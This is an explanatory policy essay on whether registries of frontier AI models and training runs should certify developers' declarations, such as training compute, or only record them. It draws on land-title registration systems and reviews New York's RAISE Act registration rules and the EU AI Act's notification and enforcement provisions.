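# Should registries of frontier AI training runs and models certify their entries or only record them?

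## What is an AI registry, and what would it mean for it to certify an entry?

An AI registry is an official list of AI developers, the models they build, or the training runs that produce those models. The registrar, which is either a public body or an organisation it appoints, keeps the list. Developers send the registrar declarations about themselves and their work, and each declaration becomes an entry. Relying parties are those who act on the entries, such as a regulator deciding whom to inspect, a company choosing a supplier, an insurer setting a premium, or a foreign government judging a rival's progress.

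Most proposals limit the registry to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. They are less clear about how much responsibility the registrar takes for the accuracy of entries. A registrar can record what a developer declares, or it can check the declaration and vouch for it. Two registries may use identical forms but differ on this, and someone who mistakes a registry that only records for one that certifies will trust claims the registrar hasn't checked.

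### Training runs, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a large neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips repeatedly pass data through the network and automatically adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and modify it cheaply, so having the weights is close to having the model. Developers usually train a finished model further, to make it follow instructions or handle a particular task, and each further run changes the weights again.

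Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. This differs from FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. For example, 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would need about 116 days to perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Compute appeals to lawmakers because more of it has generally meant a more capable model, and because a developer can estimate the total before anyone tests the model.

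Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is treated as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, unless its provider can show otherwise. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and a model below it is not a frontier model under either state's law, however well it performs. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a model can cross the threshold after its original run has finished.

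### One sentence, three kinds of entry

Suppose a registry contains the entry "Company X trained model Y with 2 × 10^26 FLOP", which is twenty times the EU threshold and twice the American one. The entry contains four claims: that a training run took place, that X carried it out, that it produced the weights now called Y, and that it used 2 × 10^26 operations. A registrar can confirm in a few minutes that X exists, but needs chip counts, logs or a data centre's cooperation to confirm the amount of compute. What the entry means depends on which of these checks the registrar has made.

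To record an entry, the registrar receives a form, may check that X sent it and filled in every field, and notes the date. A relying party may conclude that X made this declaration on that day. This is useful because X can no longer deny having made the statement, and a prosecutor who later finds different figures in X's files can compare them with the entry. But nobody outside X has any new reason to think that 2 × 10^26 is the right number. If it is wrong, the relying party bears its own loss unless it can recover from X under a contract or the law of misrepresentation. A fine on X goes to the state rather than to the party X misled.

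To certify an entry, the registrar, or a certifier it has authorised, must compare the declaration with evidence from another source and apply a stated standard. The certificate might read "within 10% of an independent estimate from cluster logs, as of 1 March". A relying party may then conclude, without repeating the work, that the figure passed that test on that date, but not that Y is safe or that nobody has trained it further since. A signature from one of X's own executives does not make a recorded entry certified, because X is still vouching for itself. Certification alone does not shift the loss away from the relying party, who must still show that X lied or the certifier was careless. In many legal systems, someone who is not a party to the certifier's contract will struggle to sue the certifier.

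A guaranteed entry is a certified entry to which the law attaches a consequence. In one version, relying parties can treat the entry as true even when it is false, so a customer who bought access to Y in good faith cannot suffer for X's misstatement. In another, a public fund, an insurer or the registrar itself compensates relying parties for their loss and then pursues X for the money. Many land registers offer such a guarantee. An insurer that priced a policy on a registered figure of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and later learned that the true figure was 6 × 10^26 could claim its loss without proving that anyone had been negligent. Compensation would help much less if a government had held back its own precautions because of the same entry, and governments are among the most likely readers of a frontier AI registry.

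### Correctness and completeness

An entry is correct if what the developer declared is true. If a developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model but declared 9 × 10^25, the entry is incorrect. The error matters because the declared figure is just below the compute threshold in California and New York law, while the true figure is above it.

A registry is complete if everyone has declared everything they had to. Suppose X also trained a model Z, with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a rented data centre abroad, and did not declare it. The registrar could confirm that every detail in the entry for Y was accurate and still not know that Z existed. A check for correctness starts with a declaration and looks for evidence to support it. An undeclared run gives the registrar no declaration to start from, so a check for completeness has to start with the chips or the data centres.

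False entries and missing entries can turn into each other. A developer that understates its compute far enough has no duty to register, so its entry is missing rather than false. Certifying every entry is therefore not enough to make a registry a trustworthy picture of who is training what.

### Where the idea of an AI registry came from

Governments kept lists of algorithms before anyone proposed a registry for frontier models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes two forerunners: a New York City list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, which began with a mayoral order in 2019, and a national algorithm registry that China announced in 2021.

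In July 2023, four months after the release of GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a registry for frontier models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They complained that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to tell them. Hadfield had advised OpenAI since 2018, and Cuéllar then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the essay. The registry would cover models slightly more capable than GPT-4 and above. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, which would keep the descriptions confidential. They would not have to hand over the weights or data files. Deploying an unregistered model, or buying its services, would be unlawful.

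A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would at least lose its registration. But the essay gives no procedure for detecting deception, and mentions auditing only as something that might prove useful later. Hadfield and her co-authors expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from those with something to hide. It might identify developers that don't register, but one that registered promptly and misstated its compute would appear scrupulous.

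Another paper from the same month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), lists disclosure and auditing as distinct, complementary ways for regulators to learn what companies are doing. Companies can disclose information voluntarily or because the law requires it, and regulators can audit them against established safety and risk-management frameworks, directly or through third parties. The Carnegie proposal relies on disclosure required by law. A registry that certified its entries would also need something like an audit.

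Hadfield then joined Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng to work the idea out in detail. McKernon and colleagues would have developers declare:

- the legal identity of the developer and how openly it has released the model;
- total parameters, and the average number active when the model runs;
- compute, including all retraining and fine-tuning;
- the amount of training data and its broad types (text, images, biological data and so on);
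- an outline of the architecture, and the combined speed of the computing clusters;
- security measures, intended uses, monitoring after release, and the results of whatever evaluations the developer has already run.

They leave out the sources and copyright status of the data, where they expected heavy resistance from the companies. They also leave out the location of the hardware, partly because they feared sabotage and espionage. This second omission is prudent, but a registrar who does not know where the chips are has little to check a compute figure against.

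Under the scheme McKernon and colleagues propose, a model would have to be registered if it reached 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one), or 10^12 active parameters. For models built around dangerous subjects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the compute threshold would be 10^23 FLOP. (Their report also puts the EU's threshold at around 10^26 FLOP, but it is actually 10^25.) Because developers would only have to register a model before deploying it publicly, the register would cover released models rather than training runs, and would omit any model its developer uses only in-house. McKernon and colleagues accept that such a model could do harm and think governments should eventually look earlier in the process.

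The report comes closest to certification where it sets margins of error for entries. Parameter counts should be within 10% of the true value, data volumes within 5%, and the compute figure within 10% "of an independent assessment of the value". For the sentence about company X, an assessor would have to arrive at a figure between roughly 1.8 and 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. But the report doesn't say who would make this assessment or when. It also says that the registry should mostly gather information that developers already hold, with no licensing and no mandatory standards. The 10% margin is therefore probably meant for deciding whether an error counts as a misstatement if one is discovered, not as a test that every entry has to pass. Developers would confirm or correct their own entries twice a year, and those who broke the rules would face fines, either daily or as a share of turnover.

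Some of the older registries that McKernon and colleagues cite as models go further than this. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, inspectors confirm what laboratories disclose, and the European Chemicals Agency evaluates the safety data that manufacturers submit. The argument for a less demanding approach in AI was that safety testing was still too immature to support binding standards. That argument is fair for safety claims but weaker for the number of operations used in training, which the same report describes as fairly simple for developers to determine from their hardware and training time.

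Only approved officials would see the entries, but anyone could use a search page to check whether a given model is on the list. Registered developers would also receive a digital certificate and a logo to display, much as a web browser shows a padlock for a secure site. The certificate would confirm that an entry exists, but the entry itself would still be recorded rather than certified. A customer who sees an official mark on a product could easily take it for approval of the entry's contents, and the report itself at one point calls the mark a "stamp of approval".

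### What the 2026 paper adds

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (February 2026), Hadfield keeps the earlier design and explains its purpose more fully. On her account, registration makes a thing "legible" to the state, a term she takes from the political scientist James Scott, who used it for the way early states mapped land and fixed surnames in order to tax people. The threshold should therefore be set where models stop being visible to government, whether or not they become dangerous at that point. She repeats that registration would require no particular tests, only reasonably comprehensive disclosure, with penalties for gaps and fraud in what developers file. The rule against using unregistered models would cover developers that never file.

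She also writes that the United States has no registration regime specific to AI. New York is now an exception because it requires large developers to register.

Hadfield's emphasis on buyers is newer. Commercial customers would face penalties if they failed to verify a model's registration, as employers do if they fail to check a worker's right to work. If software repeated that check continually, perhaps at every request to the model, the registrar could halt a dangerous model across the whole market by suspending its registration. She calls this an "off-switch". She leaves some of the design open, including whether a company that downloads a model and runs it for internal use should have to check its registration.

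The registrar needs to verify very little to use the off-switch, because it decides what is registered. It could guarantee whether Y is registered with almost no effort, by checking its own list. But it can be wrong about facts it doesn't create, such as how much compute went into Y, and a good reason to use the off-switch would usually be a fact of this kind. In Hadfield's example, a developer discloses a dangerous capability that its competitors have not yet tested for, and the registrar would then be acting on the developer's declaration.

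None of these proposals makes the registrar liable for losses caused by a false entry. Losses would shift only through contracts, in which McKernon and colleagues expect developers to warrant to large customers that their models are properly registered. Such a customer could recover from the developer if Y turned out to be missing from the list, but not if only the compute figure was false, unless the contract covered that too. Hadfield contributed to all three documents, so their agreement on disclosure without certification is one position developed over time rather than three independent findings.

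A registry of models could in principle hold both recorded and certified entries. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar scheme by Werbach for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier, and a fuller tier gives legal protections to the company that deploys it.

It is also unclear whether certification is technically possible. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that a developer had no way to prove it had spent the compute needed to train a given model. They also point out that a product such as ChatGPT combines several models with input and output filters, and that its maker keeps changing these parts, so the name "model Y" may refer to different things in March and in June. A registry that follows models over time could help, but Reuel and colleagues consider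 it an open question what the registry should contain and how anyone could verify it. McKernon and colleagues provisionally propose what it should contain, including a rule that a new version needs its own full entry once it exceeds its predecessors by about 20% in size, compute or data. For verification, they rely on the independent assessment, but no one has yet been assigned to carry it out.

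## How do land registers guarantee a title, and does the method carry over?

Governments have already had to choose between recording and certifying land ownership. A buyer needs to know whether the seller owns the land, and cannot tell by looking at it or asking the person who lives there, who may be a tenant. Until the nineteenth century, across much of Europe, a secret sale or mortgage could bind everyone. A buyer might pay in full and then lose the land to someone with an older deed (the signed document that transfers land) that nobody else had seen. Most governments responded by creating a public register, but they disagreed about how much its officials should check.

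### Filing deeds and registering rights

Under the first system, recording, a public office files copies of deeds. France and most of the United States use it. Benito Arruñada, in *Property Enforcement as Organized Consent* (2003), explains that the office must accept any deed that meets the formal requirements, even one with no legal force. If two people claim the same land, a court decides between them, ranking their deeds by when they were filed rather than when they were signed. So if an owner sells a house twice, the buyer who files first gets it, usually on condition that this buyer did not know of the other. Buyers therefore hurry to file, which keeps the files fairly complete. But the files contain both sound and defective deeds, and telling them apart requires reading every deed for the plot. Each new buyer has to pay someone to do this again.

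Germany, Spain, England and Australia use registration of rights, in which the registrar examines each application before making an entry. The registrar dates the application on arrival to hold its place in the queue, then looks for anyone whose rights it would damage and refuses it unless they consent. If the application passes, the registrar enters the new right and deletes any that have ended. The new right is then guaranteed, whereas a filed deed is only recorded. The Australian version is called the Torrens system, after the politician who introduced it. The name "registration" is confusing here because an AI developer would "register" a model under either design.

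Checking works best when the registrar has a short list of possible rights to check. Arruñada tested this on survey answers from officials in 42 jurisdictions and found that those that only record documents recognised significantly more kinds of right than those that certify titles, although he had to assign a number of rights to countries that accept any document. A registrar who certified AI entries would probably need narrow, standard fields, such as total compute to within 10%, and would have to reject free-form descriptions of a model's abilities.

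### One forged sale

Suppose Olivia owns a house worth £400,000 and is living abroad. A fraudster forges her signature on a deed and sells the house to Ben, who is honest and pays the full price. The fraudster disappears, and Ben files the deed or registers his title, depending on the country. Olivia comes home a year later.

Under recording, Olivia gets the house back, because she never agreed to sell it and filing a forged deed does not make it valid. Ben can sue the fraudster if he can find him. He can also claim against his title insurer or the professional who examined the title, if he paid for either. He has no claim against the recording office, which promised only to file the deed and did so.

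In Australia, Ben keeps the house because his title is good from the moment of registration, even though the deed was void. Olivia receives money instead, from the fraudster or the register.

Many other registers protect only the next person in the chain after the one who dealt with the fraudster. Ben dealt with the fraudster, so Olivia recovers the house. Ben's mortgage often stays attached to it, because his bank relied on a register that named him as owner. If Ben had already sold the house to Carol and she had registered, Carol would keep it and Olivia would have the claim for money.

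In every system, one innocent person has the house and another has a claim for money. The systems differ in which of them gets the house and in whether anyone solvent has to pay the claim.

Some lawyers find the contrast between the two systems too simple. Malberti (2013), in *The Different Dimensions of Recordation and Registration*, argues for asking separately what goes into the register, what legal effect an entry has, and what happens to a person who files in bad faith. Real systems mix these features. Since 1955, for example, the French office has refused a deed if the seller's own title is not on file, which is a check of sorts. Arruñada replied that an economic theory should be judged by its predictions rather than its detail. That is a fair defence of a theory about existing registers, but Malberti's distinction is more useful to someone designing a new one. A legislature could require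 thorough checks but give the entry no special legal effect, which would produce a certified entry without a guarantee.

### Why registers exist, and when checking pays

*Registries* (Arruñada, 2014) starts from a conflict between owners, who want never to lose property without consenting, and buyers, who want an honest purchase to stand. With ordinary goods, courts can satisfy both. A manufacturer that hands stock to a dealer has visibly chosen to trust that dealer, so a customer who buys from the dealer keeps the goods. A mortgage or sale of land leaves no such visible trace, so a register supplies one. It shows buyers which claims exist and gives courts evidence of what the owner agreed to, which lets courts protect honest buyers without making ownership insecure.

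On this account, judges are the key users of a register, although they seldom consult it. If judges stop trusting the entries, for instance because officials fake the filing dates, buyers soon do too. Arruñada criticises reformers who ask only the people filing documents whether a register works well. He compares them to a manufacturer that surveys its suppliers and ignores its customers. In an AI registry, the developers would be the suppliers, and a form they found quick and easy could still be of little use to an insurer or a regulator.

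Checking every application costs money, and not all land is worth it. Arruñada and Garoupa (2005), in *The Choice of Titling System in Land*, modelled when it is. Let V be the value of a plot if its title were certain. An owner who keeps the deeds private expects to lose a fraction θ₀ of that value to rival claims, disputes and sales that fall through. Recording reduces the fraction to θ₁ and costs the owner R. Registration reduces it further, to θ₂, but costs a larger amount, Q. The owner can therefore expect:

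- (1 − θ₀)V with private deeds;
- (1 − θ₁)V − R with a recorded deed;
- (1 − θ₂)V − Q with a registered right.

In the model, the government offers either public recording or public registration, and owners are free to stay out. They will record if their land's value, V, is above R/(θ₀ − θ₁), or register if V is above Q/(θ₀ − θ₂), depending on which system is offered. Owners of cheap land stay out because the fee is the same for every plot.

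In an invented example, expected losses are 5% of a plot's value with private deeds, 2% with recording and 0.5% with registration. Recording costs £300 and registration £1,500. Compared with private deeds, recording would leave owners better off for plots worth more than £10,000, and registration for plots worth more than about £33,000. The table shows how much better off each owner would be than with private deeds.

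| Value of plot | Gain if the state offers recording | Gain if the state offers registration | Effect of choosing registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £300 | £0 (owner stays out) | −£300 |
| £60,000 | £1,500 | £1,200 | −£300 |
| £200,000 | £5,700 | £7,500 | +£1,800 |

Registration is more efficient than recording if the total gain on plots like the third exceeds the combined losses on plots like the first and second. With these numbers, the gain on one £200,000 plot offsets the losses on six of the cheaper ones. If registration were cheap or effective enough to attract more owners than recording would, those losses would disappear and registration would be more efficient without any need to offset them.

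The table treats an owner's loss as society's loss. Arruñada and Garoupa let the two differ, with λ as the ratio of society's loss to the owner's. They expect λ to be below 1 for land, because when one person loses a plot another person gains it. Owners then buy more protection than society needs, which is an argument for charging them more than the protection costs. A false entry about a frontier model would probably do much of its harm to outsiders. In that case λ would be above 1, and developers who could choose how much checking to buy would buy too little.

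Arruñada and Garoupa leave open which system is better, because the answer depends on local costs and land values. Secure titles encourage owners to build and make buyers less afraid that only people with doubtful titles are selling, but both effects also increase the loss from leaving cheap land outside the system. Their comparison assumes that each system is well run, and they accept that a badly run registration system would do worse than good recording backed by private insurance.

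A frontier AI registry would hold few entries with a great deal at stake in each, so its entries would resemble the valuable plots, for which checking is worthwhile. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that checking works, meaning that θ₂ is lower than θ₁. Land registrars have long experience to support that assumption, but nobody has yet shown how much a registrar's examination would reduce errors in declared training compute.

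### Title insurance and compensation funds

American buyers who want more protection than a filed deed gives them can buy title insurance. The insurer searches the files, reports any defects so that the parties can fix them before the sale, and pays if it missed something. Arruñada reports that title insurers' losses came to only 7.9% of their revenue between 1980 and 1994. He infers that insurers mostly remove risks before the sale rather than spread them among customers. The figure is old, however, and could also mean that insurers charge too much.

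In the Arruñada–Garoupa model, title insurance strengthens the case for recording, because owners of valuable land can buy the protection that filing alone doesn't give. But in his 2014 article, Arruñada calls title insurance a palliative that duplicates costs and provides only an incomplete personal guarantee, and he points out that the firms selling such services do better when public registers are weak. He also cites MERS, a private American mortgage registry that could not reliably record who held each loan. In the autumn of 2010, the main US lenders almost stopped foreclosing on defaulters because lawsuits claimed that the lenders had registered mortgages improperly and had no right to foreclose.

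With registration of rights, the state can provide the insurance itself. HM Land Registry covers England and Wales, and its register holds more than 27 million titles to property worth nearly £9 trillion. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) shows that it paid £2,441,709 on 775 claims that year, up from £1,623,932 on 745 claims the year before. Five fraud and forgery claims took 38% of the money, and the largest payment was £580,183, for a forged transfer. Another 37% went on errors or omissions in register entries. Its *Financial statements* for 2024-25 show an indemnity fund of £43.4 million for future claims.

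The registry has 7,193 employees and an income of £500.6 million, and compensation came to about half of one per cent of that income. The guarantee costs little largely because the registry spends so much on examining applications first.

Owners also help detect fraud. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) describes a fraudulent attempt to transfer a bungalow worth £360,000. After an automatic alert about the application, the owners went to the property and found the locks changed and a For Sale sign outside. The registry cancelled the transfer. In 2024-25 its staff identified 86 fraudulent applications out of 4,429,092. That count excludes frauds nobody has noticed, but the theft of a house is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

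### What an entry can create and what it can only report

If a registrar enters Ben as the owner by mistake, and the law makes the entry conclusive, then Ben is the owner and the entry is no longer false. Legislators can arrange this because ownership consists of rights that courts enforce, and legislators can tell courts to follow the register. They cannot make an entry about training compute true in this way. If company X used 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train model Y and the registry shows 2 × 10^26, the company still used 6 × 10^26. If the registry lists two copies of the weights and there are three, all three still exist. Physical facts about land, such as the area of a field, also stay the same whatever the register says.

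A legislature could still require everyone to treat the registered compute figure as true. This would settle any legal question that depends on the figure, such as which duties a developer owes or whether a customer's contract is valid. It would not help a regulator who wants the figure as evidence of what a model can do.

Ownership rights in a model are more like rights in land. X might sell its copyright and trade secrets in Y, license them exclusively, or pledge them to a bank. If X sold the same rights to two buyers, a registrar could rank the sales by filing date, or examine each one before entering it, and the law could make the registered buyer the owner. But unlike the losing buyer of a house, who has to move out, the losing buyer of Y might already have a copy of the weights and be able to run the model as well as the winner.

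Land registers also benefit from self-interest in ways that an AI registry would not. A buyer who fails to file a deed may lose the land to someone who files first, so buyers have their own reason to file. A developer that keeps a training run off the registry loses nothing comparable, unless the law bars customers from using unregistered models, as Hadfield proposes. A false land entry also usually has a victim, like Olivia, who will eventually complain. An understated compute figure takes nothing from an identifiable owner, so the registrar cannot expect a complaint to expose it.

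Arruñada distinguishes registers that confer rights from those that mainly impose duties. His example of the second kind is a cadastre, an official survey of land parcels that governments often use for planning. Most cadastres record a person as possessing a plot on his word, because the claim brings him only obligations. A land register has to be stricter because it gives the applicant something valuable. An AI registry that only triggers safety duties is more like a cadastre. By the same reasoning, its registrar could fairly safely believe a developer that admits to using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and should be suspicious mainly of figures just below a threshold. But if only registered models could be sold, registration would be worth money to the developer, and the registrar would have more reason to check the developer's claims.

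Supporters of a guarantee can reply that a registrar can pay compensation for a wrong entry even if the entry doesn't create the fact it records. HM Land Registry already does this for errors in searches of its index map. These searches show whether a particular plot is registered, and a wrong result doesn't alter the register. The registry received about 702,000 of them in 2025-26 and paid £15,778, including costs, on seven claims over errors. An AI registry could likewise pay compensation when a certified compute figure proved wrong.

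The registrar's task would be harder, though, because it could not look up a compute figure in its own files. The relying party would also have to discover the error before the guarantee could pay, however large the loss. HM Land Registry can spread its claims over millions of titles, but a frontier registry would have few entries, and one false figure could affect every customer of a widely used model. However, a frontier developer is usually a large company with assets, so a fund that had paid out could hope to recover the money from it. HM Land Registry recovered only £112,192 from those at fault in 2025-26.

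A registry also needs reliable checks before it offers a guarantee. Arruñada and Garoupa note that many American jurisdictions abolished their Torrens registers after too many failures had bankrupted them. An AI registry that promised to pay for wrong compute figures without knowing how often its checks miss an error would run the same risk, and it would have far fewer entries over which to spread the cost.

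## What do today's laws do with what developers declare?

None of the main AI laws entitles someone who relies on a false entry to compensation from the registrar. New York, the European Union and China each require some companies to make declarations to a public body, while California requires them to publish documents instead. New York registers companies, the EU collects notices about individual models, and China takes filings on services offered to the public. Most of these entries are recorded without being certified, although EU and Chinese officials have more scope than New York's to check declarations.

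### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, complaining that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, and signed an amended version in March 2026. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Unlike California, however, New York requires developers to register. The registration rules are in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, and the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives their full text.

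Section 1428 prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even partly, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. According to the National Law Review, a developer is "large" if it has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue can therefore train a model far above the compute threshold without registering. The duty to file falls on developers, not their customers, so a New York bank that bought access to an unregistered model would probably not break section 1428, though it would break the rule that Hadfield proposes.

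The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its head office and of each office in New York;
- its owners, above a certain size of stake;
- three contacts, who will answer inquiries from government.

Private developers must disclose more about their owners than public ones. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent trades on a stock exchange, the statement lists only owners of 50% or more. A private developer would therefore have to name an investor with a 20% stake, but could omit that investor from its next statement after going public.

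None of this information is about a particular model. Company X, which in the earlier example trained model Y with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, could register in New York without mentioning Y, the training run or the compute. The New York register would support none of the four claims in that example entry, only their underlying assumption that X exists. X could start ten more runs the following year without filing anything new, because a new run changes none of the listed information.

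This makes the renewal rule hard to apply. X must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially or ownership of a frontier model is transferred. But officials who have never received a list of X's models cannot easily tell when one has a new owner. Section 1428 also does not define "ownership" of a model.

Officials could close this gap without new legislation. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. Section 1428 lets DIGIT design the form and require further information, so it could add questions about models, runs and compute.

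The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A developer obtains access, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submits its statement. Coverage of the launch in the National Law Review and The Paypers mentions no question about individual models or runs, but neither outlet reproduces the form, so it is unclear whether DIGIT has used its power to ask about them.

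### New York's penalties and its public list

A developer that files false information faces a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day it doesn't correct the filing, after notice and a hearing. The same daily rate applies to a developer that doesn't file at all. Over a year this comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register.

A penalty of $1,000 a day may be enough for a wrong address, but section 1428 would impose the same penalty for a false compute figure if DIGIT added one to the form. The penalty depends on how long an error lasts, not on how serious it is. It gives developers a reason to correct an error once someone has found it, but only a weak reason to avoid making it. Section 1428 does not require officials to look for errors, and does not expressly let them remove a developer from the list for making one.

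The RAISE Act sets larger penalties for other violations, such as not publishing a required document, making certain misleading statements, or not reporting a serious incident. For these, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. But the National Law Review notes that private parties cannot sue under the Act. A customer who lost money by relying on a false statement would need another legal ground for a claim.

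DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. It must leave out their contact details, which suggests that it may publish the rest of each statement, though section 1428 doesn't require it to. A developer's presence on the list shows only that it has filed a statement, not that the statement is true, that the developer complies with the rest of the Act, or that it has declared any particular model. New York therefore only records its entries, which contain mostly corporate information.

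The state also gets information about models by other routes. A developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large developer must include the results of its risk assessments. Large developers must also send DIGIT a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. DIGIT might therefore learn from X's risk summary about an unreleased model that X's entry in the register doesn't mention.

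New York has also founded a center that could check some of developers' claims. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, began with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state, according to the state university system (SUNY, 2026). The center will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, which are their published plans for assessing and reducing severe risks.

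The centre can judge whether the plan is good when it reviews a framework, and it might discover by testing a model that the developer has misdescribed what the model can do. Neither task involves checking the disclosure statement, and section 1428 does not require the centre's approval for inclusion on the list.

DIGIT is new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local radio report from September 2026, says that its first full-time employee has been appointed and that more will follow. Other staff at the Department of Financial Services were already working on the Act. DIGIT will also receive reports of suspected incidents from the public, which could reveal errors it would not have found by reading disclosure statements. It will publish an annual summary of the incident reports it receives.

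### How a model gets onto the EU's list

The EU's AI Act requires notice of each model rather than each developer. Article 52 sets out the procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, reproduces the text as it stood in July 2026 in *Article 52*. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or it becomes known that it will. The company will usually know in advance, because it has to reserve thousands of chips for months. A recital of the Act, shown beside the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, gives this as a reason for early notice. The notice may therefore describe a plan, and the completed run may use more or less compute than the company expected. Article 52 itself does not require the company to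 send a final figure.

X must send its notice with the information needed to show that Y has met the condition. But a developer that understates its compute enough to stay below the threshold sends neither, so this requirement does little to expose false figures.

X may also argue that Y, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission must reject this argument if X fails to substantiate it. Here an official does evaluate the content of a declaration, but the dispute is about how much risk Y poses, not the amount of compute, which X has already conceded.

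If X sends nothing, the Commission can still designate Y, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that this panel consists of 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. An annex to the Act sets out the criteria for designation, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark performance and number of users, as well as compute. The Commission could therefore designate Y without establishing exactly how many operations X had used. After six months, X could ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if it had new reasons.

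A designation creates the legal status it announces, as the registration of a land title does. But the presumption applies without a decision to any model above the threshold, even if its provider has told nobody. A model's absence from the Commission's list therefore would not show that it was free of the extra duties.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish that list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no deadline and does not specify what an entry should contain. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the Commission has published the list. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives providers an email address for their notices and directs them to guidelines and templates, but includes no list of models. The page also states that the 10^25 threshold is under review.

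If Y did appear on such a list, a reader could conclude that the Commission regarded it as a model with systemic risk, but could not tell without a further note how it came to be listed. X might have notified the Commission, which then checked nothing, and the entry would only be a record. Or the Commission might have studied Y and designated it, and the entry would come close to certifying Y's legal classification. The Commission would not be vouching for a compute figure in either case.

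### What the EU can do to check

The AI Office has had formal enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

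Before August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to offer access to their models. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, but that Anthropic had not yet given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings. The AI Office can now penalise a provider that refuses access for an evaluation, which helps it find out what a model can do. An evaluation reveals much less about how much compute was used in training, because developers can reach similar performance with quite different amounts.

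The power to demand documents is more useful for compute. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which covers the computing resources used in training, and give it to the AI Office on request. Openly released models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The Office can therefore ask for figures from a provider that has sent no notice because it claims to be below the threshold. Officials can compare those figures with the Commission's guidelines on how providers should estimate compute. But the documents come from the provider, so officials would need other evidence, such as records from the data centre, to test them.

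The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. A legal summary on Mondaq describes two sets. One concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Nothing in Mondaq's description suggests that either set asked providers to prove their training compute. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that the Commission wanted information from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

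The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had already reported on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and believed 20 models still lacked one. It could compare the two because both the models and the summaries are public. Article 52 notices go to the Commission privately, so nobody outside the Commission can check them this way. Once the list exists, outsiders will be able to see whether well-known models are missing from it, but they still won't be able to check for models that a developer keeps to itself.

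If X had an annual turnover of €10 billion and gave the AI Office incorrect compute records in answer to a formal request, the fine could reach €300 million. New York's daily penalty would take more than 800 years to reach that sum. Liability for false answers does not cover an Article 52 notice, which is not an answer to a request, so the Commission would probably have to treat a false notice as a breach of Article 52. The AI Office could avoid this difficulty by formally requesting the records behind the notice, since X would then risk a fine for any false figure in its reply.

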